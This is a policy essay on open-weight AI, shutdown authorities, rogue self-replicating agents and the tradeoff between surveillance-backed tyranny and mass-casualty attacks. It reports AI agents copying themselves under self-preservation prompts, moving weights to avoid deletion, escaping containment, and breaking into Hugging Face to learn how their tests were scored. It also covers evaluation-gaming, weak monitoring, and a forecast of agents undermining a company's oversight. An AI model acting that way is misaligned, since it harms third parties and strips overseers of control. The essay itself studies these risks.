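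Open weights could help such groups because no provider can close their accounts. But translating propaganda or planning supplies does not take a frontier model, and people can already download many models that are good enough for these tasks. Stopping the release of new open models would therefore do little to prevent this kind of terrorism. It would make more difference to attacks that today's open models are too weak to support, but the evidence is weakest for those attacks.

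## AI agents that no authority can shut down

When a person plans an attack with a chatbot's help, the attack usually stops if police arrest that person, but an AI agent might continue an attack after its user is arrested. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs, sending messages or spending money. The software keeps prompting the model for the next step until the task is over.

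A shutdown authority is a body with both the legal and the technical power to stop an AI system from running. A judge can order an unknown person to switch off an agent, but the order has no effect unless somebody can find the machine running it.

### Five places to stop an agent

An agent needs a model, a computer, a network connection and usually money. Several organisations may supply these, and each can cut the agent off.

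| Control point | Closed model, known customer | Downloaded model, unknown operator |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can close the account or withdraw the model | Has no control over the copy |
| Cloud host | Can turn off the rented machines | Can do so only if the agent rents machines and the host notices it |
| Hardware owner | Can unplug the machine | May be the operator, or may not know the agent is there |
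| Payment service | Can freeze the account | Can do so only if the agent uses that service |
| Network company | Can disconnect the machine | Has to work out which traffic is the agent's |

The first row changes most, because a developer gives up control when it publishes the weights. How much the other rows change depends on the operator. If the operator is anonymous, a host may not know which accounts to close. A hostile operator can move the agent to another host and restart it. An absent operator won't answer warnings, but won't restart the agent after somebody turns it off.

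A provider may be unable to stop an agent even when the model is closed. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that Irregular, a lab that tests AI security, saw agents switch to a different model without a human telling them to. If an agent can do that, it can continue on someone else's model after its first provider closes the account.

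### Malice, neglect and self-support

A malicious person might keep an agent running to steal money or damage computers. The agent doesn't have to be good at surviving, because this person pays the bills and repairs whatever breaks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to launch agents that copy themselves. To end such an attack permanently, the authorities would probably have to find the person running it.

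Other agents might keep running through neglect. Suppose a small company sets up an agent to buy advertising and then goes out of business, but the agent's computer is still billed to a forgotten bank card. The agent keeps placing orders until the card expires. This already happens with ordinary software. Conficker, a computer worm released in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later, long after its creators seemed to have abandoned it.

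A self-sustaining agent would earn or steal what it needs and copy itself to other machines. It would keep running even if the person who launched it were arrested or their payment card expired. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a copy only if it works, includes the weights, the surrounding software and everything else needed to run them, and was made without human supervision.

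An agent might copy itself without aiming to survive. One test in the same framework gives agents the ordinary job of keeping a service running as demand changes, and checks whether they copy themselves to do it. A careless instruction could therefore produce what looks like a rogue agent.

### What agents have managed so far

In 2024, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed whether AI agents outside human control could get computing power, earn enough to pay for it, and survive attempts to shut them down. It called this rogue replication and found no decisive barrier to it happening on a large scale, although the models of the time were not capable of it.

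AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, separately tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of that year were most successful at the early stages, getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. AISI notes that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being told.

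Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai got a more alarming result. According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), they tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed." But the prompts gave the models the goal of self-preservation, and copying files to another computer is much easier than earning enough money to keep running there.

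*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) compared the two studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative." The rating means that the studies point in opposite directions, not that replication is unlikely. Neither study showed an agent sustaining itself unaided through a realistic series of obstacles. The paper adds that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test, since it would involve letting an agent loose.

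Their review is out of date because it covers models only up to mid-2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to remove. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months. All four companies stayed in the exercise, but any of them could have withdrawn without an announcement, and might have done so if its results had been worse.

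In June, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) concluded that agents could not yet replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques. It also cites experiments in which models moved other models' weights to different servers to save them from deletion. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) reports that by October, agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them and broken into other people's systems. Full escape, in which an agent operates independently of its developer, remained hypothetical.

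### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off many of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and from the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that they could not solve honestly. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their method, and they joined the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

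The agents do not seem to have been trying to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, so that the others could learn from the results. The projects on the message board still outlasted the agents that started them. A group of agents can therefore persist even if its members make no effort to keep themselves running.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could take steps that nobody could have taken with downloaded models. Its staff stopped the test on 19 July and soon blocked anyone from running it again. By 23 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked up the weights. On 25 July they stopped training and using the main model involved and everything derived from it. They then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July, so OpenAI took ten days to stop every copy on its own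 computers.

If the 700 agents had been running on downloaded weights in several countries, no company could have cut off access to those weights. Hugging Face could still have repaired its systems and changed its passwords, as it did, but it could not have stopped the agents from attacking somebody else. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model the attackers were using.

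But OpenAI's control neither prevented nor ended the attack. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline, which wiped the message board, but it resumed testing two days later. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face by 11 July. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July.

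By then the attack had been over for a week. Activity had fallen from 12 July onwards, which Wijk and his co-authors attribute to a lack of useful results and to many agents' runs ending, including those of the main coordinators. A malicious operator could have started more runs.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the company had software for monitoring agents' reasoning but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since the company had improved the monitors after learning what to look for. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI has also clarified who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and eventually wants the most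 serious cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

These changes address the main failure, which was that people who could stop the agents didn't realise they should. The changes would not help against somebody who wanted the attack to succeed. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave such protections out.

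Stopping an agent may not stop others from continuing its work. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of a server. A shutdown authority would therefore have to clean up the affected computers as well as turn off the agents.

### Could a rogue agent pay its way?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* that matching a system's real-world performance takes computing power and software as well as the downloaded weights, and that critics of open models overlook this. A self-sustaining agent would have to keep paying for the computing power and software.

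Suppose each copy of an agent earns $60 a day, pays $50 a day for rented computing, and needs $300 to set up another copy. If the copies pool their savings, each one pays for a new copy every 30 days.

- If hosts and payment services shut down a copy after 20 days on average, each copy leaves only two-thirds of a successor. A population of 1,000 falls to about 17 after ten generations.
- If they take 60 days, each copy leaves two successors, and the 1,000 become about a million.

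The numbers are invented, but they show how defenders could stop the agent without finding every copy, as long as they shut copies down faster than the copies could pay for replacements. If people using better AI undercut the agent's prices and its income fell to $45 a day, it would also run out of money, even if nobody noticed it.

This reasoning fails if a malicious person covers the losses, or if the agent runs on stolen computers and pays nothing. Eventual bankruptcy also doesn't limit the damage an agent can do before it runs out of money.

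Size creates another difficulty for a rogue agent. A model small enough to run unnoticed on ordinary computers may be too weak to earn money or keep control of those computers, while a stronger one may need a cluster of chips whose loss somebody is likely to notice. A commenter in *Algorithmic perfection*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the best case. A more worrying possibility is that somebody will train a small model specifically to spread, and that it will move across the internet like the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000. Small models are improving, so size will probably offer less protection in the future.

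Defenders should usually have better models and far more computing power than a rogue agent. The same commenter cites research suggesting that attackers won't gain a large advantage as AI improves. That is reassuring about the security of big companies, but an agent looking for free computers would pick ones that nobody maintains, whose owners may not be using AI to defend them.

### Are closed systems the more urgent danger?

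Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody, including the big companies, knows how to align AI, which means making it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If the companies solved this, their closed models would be about six months ahead of the open ones and could help people prepare. On this view, the most dangerous agents will appear first inside the leading companies, and open weights are a smaller worry.

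The July incident supports the first part of this argument. OpenAI had never intended to release the model most responsible, so a ban on publishing weights would have made no difference. In August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents would probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the group. As staff handed more work to AI, the group could come to control the company, and its control could extend further if governments depended on the company's systems.

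Her forecast covers only the ability to take the first step. The later steps require people to keep handing over work without noticing what has happened, and OpenAI's staff did eventually notice. But her scenario shows a weakness in relying on a company to shut agents down. If the agents controlled the systems that staff use to find and stop them, the company might be unable to shut them down even though it still had the authority to do so.

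Closed systems are probably the more urgent danger because the strongest models are closed, but open-weight models soon match them. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills. At that pace, open-weight models would match the July agents between November 2026 and February 2027, though Kimi K3's distance from the leading American models suggests that it could take longer. Six months' warning is useful only if companies and governments spend it repairing the weaknesses that such agents would exploit, and if the companies report what they see. OpenAI published its account after Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

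### Who should hold the switch?

An authority that could shut down every dangerous AI agent could also shut down anyone else's. A ruler could use this power against a dissident's private assistant, an opposition party's campaign software or a newspaper's research tools. If most work depended on AI, a ruler might be able to make a city or a company obey just by threatening to switch its AI off.

The danger of abuse differs greatly between control points. When OpenAI stops its own tests, it gains no power over the public. The US government had much more reach in June, when its order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from customers worldwide. To stop downloaded models too, an authority would need access to privately owned computers or controls built into their chips. A tyrant would want this kind of control most, but it is also the only kind that could stop a hostile person with a private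 cluster.

Governments have already used the more ordinary control points against protesters. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access for about five days, which also disrupted people who had nothing to do with the protests. The protests continued, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February. In 2022 Canada's government declared an emergency, and banks then froze the accounts of people involved in the truckers' protests without needing court orders. Almost two years later, a federal judge ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable.

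Requiring a judge's approval first would have protected those account holders better. Computer security offers a good precedent. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove one hacking group's tools from hundreds of private computers in the United States without telling the owners beforehand. The FBI left other malicious software alone. A judge could similarly authorise officials to stop one group of agents without giving those officials power over anyone else's agents.

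The difficulty is how fast agents can act. The July agents went from finding passwords to controlling Hugging Face's servers in about two days. One solution would be to let a host pause an agent immediately, but make the pause expire after perhaps 72 hours unless a judge renewed it. A user whose agent was paused by mistake would then lose the use of it for three days. That could still ruin a dissident's plans if the pause began the day before an election, so officials would have to publish their reasons afterwards and compensate people they had wrongly cut off.

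Requiring several independent parties to turn their keys would add further delay, so it suits a long shutdown better than a short pause.

Limiting the grounds for a shutdown may matter most. The law could allow one only when an agent is breaking into computers or doing similar harm, and apply the order only to the running copies of that agent, not to everyone who uses the same model. It could also cover abandoned agents. Shutting down an agent that nobody wants does little harm, but an agent run by an anonymous dissident may look exactly like an abandoned one. A notice period would help to tell them apart by giving the operator time to object through a lawyer without giving a name.

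None of these rules would restrain a government that controlled the judges and the other keyholders. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, therefore prefers several independent control points to one bigger switch, with different organisations able to cut off an agent's weights, passwords, money, computing power and network access. The dates in the title are one commentator's forecast. The design makes sense politically as well as for safety, since a ruler would have to win over many organisations to silence everyone.

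Hosting companies and payment services acting separately would leave some agents running. They could probably cut off an agent that had to earn money to keep operating, even if they missed some copies. They could do much less about a malicious person with a downloaded model, a private cluster and enough money to run it. Shutting down that person's machines would take either an ordinary police investigation or a switch built into everyone's hardware.

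## Weighing lasting tyranny against mass death

A shutdown switch in everyone's hardware might stop an AI agent before it killed anybody, but a ruler who controlled the switch could use it to stay in power. Whether the protection is worth the danger depends partly on which disaster would be worse. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* describes the size of a risk by its probability, its scope (how many people it affects) and its intensity (how badly it affects each of them). Comparing an attack with a tyranny also requires considering how long the harm lasts, whether people can recover, and what later generations inherit.

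An attack that only just met Bostrom's threshold for devastation would kill 1.2 billion people, perhaps within months. The 6.8 billion survivors would grieve, and many might go hungry for years, but they could rebuild. The Black Death killed at least a quarter of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population recovered within about two centuries. A worldwide tyranny might kill far fewer people but make life worse for everyone, including those born long afterwards, and its subjects might have no way to end it.

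### Deaths caused by governments

Governments have already caused mass death many times. In *20th Century Democide*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimates that they murdered 262 million people between 1900 and 1999. He raised his earlier total of 174 million by adding 38 million for the famine under Mao from 1958 to 1962, which he had previously counted as zero, and 50 million for deaths under colonial rule. A third of the total comes from these two later decisions about what to include. Barbara Harff, a genocide scholar who reviewed Rummel's work critically, points out that "democide" is also a broader category than genocide.

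The economist Bryan Caplan gives lower figures in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He puts the civilian death toll at about 20 million for the Soviet Union, 25 million for Nazi Germany and 65 million for Maoist China, including 30 million in the famine. He suspects the Soviet figure is too low, because historians could not study Soviet records freely until the 1990s.

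Rummel's total averages 2.6 million deaths a year, in a century when the world's population averaged about 3 billion. At the same rate per person, governments today would kill about 7 million people a year, taking roughly 175 years to kill 1.2 billion. No terrorist group has come close to these numbers. This record is a good reason to fear governments more than small groups, but it is weak evidence of how many people a small group could kill with a weapon that no such group has had before.

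### Why past tyrannies ended

Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or just unlucky. He uses "totalitarian" to mean governments that tried to remake human behavior through terror, propaganda and control of the economy. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad.

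Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors relaxed the terror. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China toward a market economy. The Soviet Union collapsed after the party gave the top job to a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev. Poverty does not explain these changes, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

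Caplan argues that officials lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals in technology and weapons. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

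Caplan therefore worries less about better surveillance than about technologies that could solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans to expose sceptics in the ruling party, genetic screening for obedience, and drugs that keep a dictator alive. Better surveillance would help to catch dissidents, but Stalin and Mao could already do that, and senior officials, not dissidents, changed their regimes.

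He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000. His estimate changes to

- 3 per cent if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide how to use it
- 10 per cent if governments regulate that screening extensively
- 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall
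- 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one

Caplan admits that his 5 per cent estimate is guesswork, but nearly all of it has to come from futures in which countries merge. He therefore disagrees with Bostrom mainly about global governance rather than surveillance.

Spread evenly, 5 per cent over 1,000 years is about 0.5 per cent a century. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates 0.3 per cent for roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology makes lasting entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. The similarity between the two results is weak evidence for either, because the article once gave a figure of about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times lower, according to David Althaus. He thinks the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling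 a significant part of humanity's future is considerably higher than that earlier figure, though he hadn't thought much about it. Better estimates may take a while, since *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on LessWrong, finds little empirical work on AI-enabled coups as a route to totalitarianism.

Caplan gave AI only a small part in his argument. Bostrom's 2006 paper *What is a Singleton?* had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly long enough. The short open-weight lag supports him, at least for models that developers release. But Holden Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* that if AI sped up research enough, a lead of a few months could be worth several centuries of scientific progress.

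### How AI could make a regime last

The most detailed argument that AI could remove the old causes of collapse is *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the report in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It could

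1. train an AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal
2. give that AI control of the army and police, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution
3. store copies of the AI's weights in several places
4. reload the original copy from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

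Succession would no longer be a problem, because the AI would not die. Revolt would be much harder if machines did the work of soldiers and police. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rulers will find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones.

Digital systems differ most from human officials in their drift, the gradual change in what they believe and want. Suppose the regime keeps three copies of the AI's weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted between checks. If one copy changes, the regime can repair it from the other two. The chance that at least two are corrupted between the same checks is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance that a majority are corrupted is about 1 in 100 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If the developers misunderstood something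 when they trained the AI, every copy would contain the same mistake and the checks would preserve it.

A regime could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to survive for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity." Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling at each stage. It would then have a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven stages, which cover 1,270 years. If the risk were instead 10 per cent every decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about 1 in 38,000. The argument therefore depends on rulers continually making themselves safer, which no dynasty or party has yet managed for long.

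### The case against permanence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Robin Hanson replies that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but people keep altering it and it tends to decay. These examples are good reasons to doubt that a regime would stay the same by accident. They are weaker evidence about a regime that deliberately checks for changes, since no nation has ever been able to compare its current officials with exact copies of its founders.

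MacAskill wants the world to delay irreversible decisions while people debate what a good society would be, and to stop any one country or ideology from taking over in the meantime. Hanson also thinks MacAskill overlooks the danger that a central power strong enough to do this could make its own values permanent.

Competition between societies may be the hardest cause of change to eliminate. Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible but accepts that a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad. That competition could end if one country gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers made an enforceable agreement to divide up territory, or if defence became much easier than attack. He adds that a free society can always lock itself in later but may never get the chance to undo it. Over a long enough period, this asymmetry favors lock-in even if few governments want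 it.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because AI systems can cross borders and police can't intimidate them into confessing. Automation would also leave many citizens unemployed and resentful, but their resentment would matter less to a ruler who no longer needed workers or human soldiers. The argument about disobedient AI assumes that the regime fails to align its systems, and those systems might then endanger its citizens too.

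Past dictatorships did tend to soften. In a blog post on Orwell, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan writes that stable regimes attract cautious opportunists, who after two generations greatly outnumber the fanatics. But a dictatorship can soften without ending. Egorov and Sonin (2024) report in *Authoritarian Institutions* that the share of countries that are not democracies fell dramatically after the Soviet collapse but then stabilised, and that those countries' share of world GDP has been rising. If officials in a dictatorship stop seeing freer countries as richer, they lose one of the reasons Caplan gives for reform.

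### A worked example

Suppose an attack kills 15 per cent of 8 billion people and each victim loses 40 years of life. The total loss is 1.2 billion × 40, or 48 billion life-years. Suppose also that a world tyranny takes away a tenth of everyone's wellbeing, so that people would value 40 years under the regime as much as 36 years of freedom. The yearly loss is then 8 billion × 0.1, or 0.8 billion life-years, which adds up to the loss from the attack after 60 years. If the tyranny takes away three tenths, the yearly loss is 2.4 billion life-years and reaches the same total after 20 years. An attack that killed 10 million people would cause a loss of 0.4 billion life-years, which the milder tyranny would match in six months.

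All these numbers are invented, but some real tyrannies have lasted longer than these periods. The Soviet Communists ruled for 74 years, and North Korea's ruling family has been in power since 1948. A worldwide tyranny therefore does not have to be permanent to be worse than the attack. If the milder tyranny also killed about 7 million people a year, Rummel's rate for the twentieth century, it would be as bad as the attack after 45 years instead of 60.

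The two disasters may not be equally likely, so the table shows how many times more likely the attack would have to be than lasting tyranny for their expected harms to be equal.

| Length of the tyranny | If it removes a tenth of wellbeing | If it removes three tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.3 | 1 |
| 60 years | 1 | 3 |
| 200 years | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 years | 17 | 50 |

80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of a tyranny this century is 0.3 per cent. If that is right, and the tyranny would last 1,000 years and remove a tenth of wellbeing, the attack would matter as much if it had a 5 per cent chance of happening.

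Governments can only change the odds of either outcome. If a surveillance system reduced the chance of the attack this century from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it would save 0.48 billion life-years on average. A 200-year tyranny that removes a tenth of wellbeing is equivalent to losing 160 billion life-years. The system would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the chance of that tyranny by more than 0.3 percentage points. Nobody can estimate political risks that precisely, so people could agree on every other number and still disagree about the system.

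Taken literally, Caplan's figures imply that world government would not be worth having even to prevent an attack that was otherwise certain. If uniting the world raised the chance of a 1,000-year tyranny from 0.1 to 25 per cent, the expected loss would be about 200 billion life-years. But the figures describe what Caplan would believe if he learned that countries had merged, not what a particular, carefully limited treaty would cause. The conclusion also depends on giving people who live many centuries from now the same weight as people alive today.

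Some people would give later wellbeing less weight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the loss from even an everlasting tyranny of the milder kind would be about 27 billion life-years, slightly less than the attack's 28 billion. At 1 per cent, the loss from the tyranny would be about twice that from the attack. Many philosophers reject discounting because a person born in 2400 can suffer as much as one born today, but they should still allow for the chance that the regime will collapse. A regime with a 3 per cent chance of falling each year lasts 33 years on average, and the loss from it would be little more than half that from the attack, even without discounting.

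### Extinction, rights and lives worth living

If an attack killed everyone, people alive today would lose 320 billion life-years, as much as would be lost in 400 years of the milder tyranny. Future generations would also never exist. Anyone who counts that as a loss will usually consider extinction far worse than a tyranny whose subjects still have lives worth living.

MacAskill thinks this reasoning exaggerates how special extinction is. He guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would be more than 50 per cent likely to build a civilization eventually. He also puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If these other civilizations would be as good as a human one, preventing extinction might be worth, say, 75 per cent less than it seems. Nobody has ever observed such events, so these guesses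 should not reassure anyone very much.

Life under tyranny could also be worse than the example assumes. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If everyone's wellbeing in the example fell from 1 to −0.1, slightly worse than not being alive, the loss would be 8.8 billion life-years a year and would match the loss from the attack in five and a half years. MacAskill notes that people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment.

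But MacAskill also expects most subjects of a dictatorship after AGI to support it, because the rulers would have designed them to. Such a regime would not need secret police. These people might have excellent lives if wellbeing consists only of pleasant feelings. But if it also requires freedom, or an accurate understanding of one's situation, their contentment would make things worse, because few people would want to escape.

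Adding up life-years also allows small losses to outweigh deaths. By the same arithmetic, a rule that reduced everyone's wellbeing by a thousandth would be as bad as the attack after 6,000 years. Many people think no number of minor burdens can be as bad as killing a billion people, so they would give the attack more weight than the example does. Rights can also count against the remedy. Someone who believes the state may not search innocent people without cause will not accept a worldwide search just because it reduces expected deaths.

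A tyranny might also cover only part of the world. If it removed a tenth of wellbeing in a country of 1.4 billion people, it would take more than 340 years to equal the harm of the larger attack, but less than three to equal that of an attack that killed 10 million. 80,000 Hours thinks a regime entrenched in one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to affect the distant future, because the regime could buy, copy or steal technology invented elsewhere. Its subjects would have a better chance of recovery than those of a world government, since foreign rivals and examples would still exist.

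### How each disaster can lead to the other

On 27 February 1933 a fire destroyed much of the Reichstag, the German parliament. The next day the government suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and within a month parliament had let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Hitler was already chancellor, so the fire was mainly a pretext for taking more power. After the attacks of 2001, the United States expanded surveillance but kept its elections and courts. An attack seems most likely to end in tyranny if someone who wants absolute power already holds high office.

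Fear of a disaster could lead to tyranny even if the disaster never happens. MacAskill points out that fear of widely accessible bioweapons would give leaders a reason to build surveillance that also secured their own power. Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could persuade countries to form a world government that later became totalitarian. He argues that moderation and inaction are underrated, and that countries which "did nothing" about poverty often became rich. A presumption in favor of inaction is sensible when a government can wait and try again, but it is a poor guide to dealing with a virus that one person could release.

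When Caplan summarised his chapter on Econlib (2005), a reader objected that a world government would deprive a would-be despot of the foreign enemy that usually justifies emergency powers. But the apocalyptic residual could serve the same purpose, because if anyone might be making a plague at home, a ruler would always have an enemy to cite.

If 5 per cent of attacks like the one in the example led to a 1,000-year tyranny that removed a tenth of wellbeing, the expected loss from each attack would rise by 40 billion life-years, nearly doubling. People who care mainly about freedom therefore have a strong reason to prevent attacks.

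Tyrannies also cause mass death, through deliberate killing, famine and war. Their repression may create new attackers too. Caplan thinks totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters, because reporting bad news can look like disloyalty. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such governments can be very effective once they take a goal seriously, as the speed of the Soviet atomic bomb project showed.

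Secrecy makes dangerous research even riskier. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but an engineered pandemic virus would, and a regime that hid its escape could cause the disaster that its surveillance was supposed to prevent.

### Which beliefs lead to which conclusion

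People who disagree about priorities often disagree about one of the following beliefs.

| Belief | Makes it more urgent to prevent |
|---|---|
| An attack could kill everyone, and the loss of future generations matters | Attacks |
| Survivors of an attack would rebuild within a century or two | Tyranny |
| AI could keep a regime's goals fixed and its army loyal | Tyranny |
| Rivals, drift and mistakes will keep bringing regimes down | Attacks |
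| Subjects who love their ruler have good lives | Attacks |
| No number of smaller losses can be as bad as a billion killings | Attacks, unless the tyranny would also kill on that scale |

Giving full weight to people in the distant future could support prioritizing the prevention of either tyranny or mass death. It makes both extinction and permanent tyranny look much worse, but matters less for an attack that people recover from or a regime that falls after 50 years.

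None of these beliefs alone settles whether developers should publish a model. People who fear tyranny most have little reason to want models published if private models would be useless against an army of drones. Even someone who fears mass death most might oppose a world government if screening DNA orders would prevent nearly as many attacks with much less risk to freedom.

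## Acting before or after a first disaster

People who agree about which danger is worse can still disagree about when to act. A government could restrict open-weight models or expand surveillance now, or it could wait until someone has used AI to do serious harm. If it acts now, it may take away people's freedoms in order to prevent attacks that would never have happened, but the world may not be able to recover from the first attack if the government waits.

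### Bostrom's argument about timing

In his case for surveillance, Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build the High-tech Panopticon once a dangerous technology appears. The system would take years to build, and the warning might last only days. In his hypothetical example, a leading biology laboratory published a paper last week, and a blogger seeking page views is now explaining how anybody could use the result for mass destruction.

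Treaties can be even slower, because governments have to negotiate terms and set up institutions, and one country may change its mind before another agrees. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom estimates that scrapping most of their weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A public warning might even come after the disaster, if officials cannot describe the danger without teaching people how to cause it.

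Bostrom proposes keeping a surveillance system on standby. Such a system would tempt every later government to misuse it, whether or not an emergency ever came. If the chance of serious misuse were 1 per cent a year, the chance of it happening at least once in 30 years would be 26 per cent. He accepts that such a project might increase the risk of totalitarianism on balance, but thinks the protection could still be worth it.

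His point about timing applies to any defence that takes years to build, and many defences would not tempt anyone to misuse them. A ruler cannot use a vaccine factory to find dissidents, for example. Someone can therefore agree that governments must prepare early and still reject the Panopticon.

### Alexander's case for waiting

In August 2026 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten against campaigning for a ban on open weights. He thinks the attacks of September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in all show that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them. He concludes that safety advocates should use their political support for preventive action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI as such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

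Alexander thinks criminal misuse fails the test. Hackers would do billions of dollars of damage, and the government would act long before the internet collapsed. AI would also make bioterrorism twice as effective before it made it 1,000 times as effective, so the panicked ban he predicts would come while attacks still killed few people. Demanding a ban now would use up goodwill fighting a strong coalition and still fail. He also thinks the benefits of open weights are large enough that their supporters deserve a chance to show that defenders can cope.

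He names the strongest objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is still only a modest help. Going from twice as effective to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. If serious attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance that none happens in t years is e^(−t/2):

- If effectiveness doubles every four months, the interval lasts three years, and there is a 22 per cent chance of no attempt.
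- If it doubles every month, the interval lasts nine months, and the chance is 69 per cent.

Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. If attempts rose to two a year, the 69 per cent would fall to 22 per cent. But an attempt serves as a warning only if investigators discover that AI helped, and an attacker who uses a downloaded model leaves no records with a provider.

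Bostrom and Alexander agree about much of the politics. Bostrom also expects strong public support for drastic measures after a few major cities are destroyed, and fears that the will to act may never appear without such a disaster. They disagree about how much a government could still do by then.

### When waiting is safe

Waiting makes sense if harm grows gradually, if the world can survive the first serious event, and if governments can still respond effectively afterwards.

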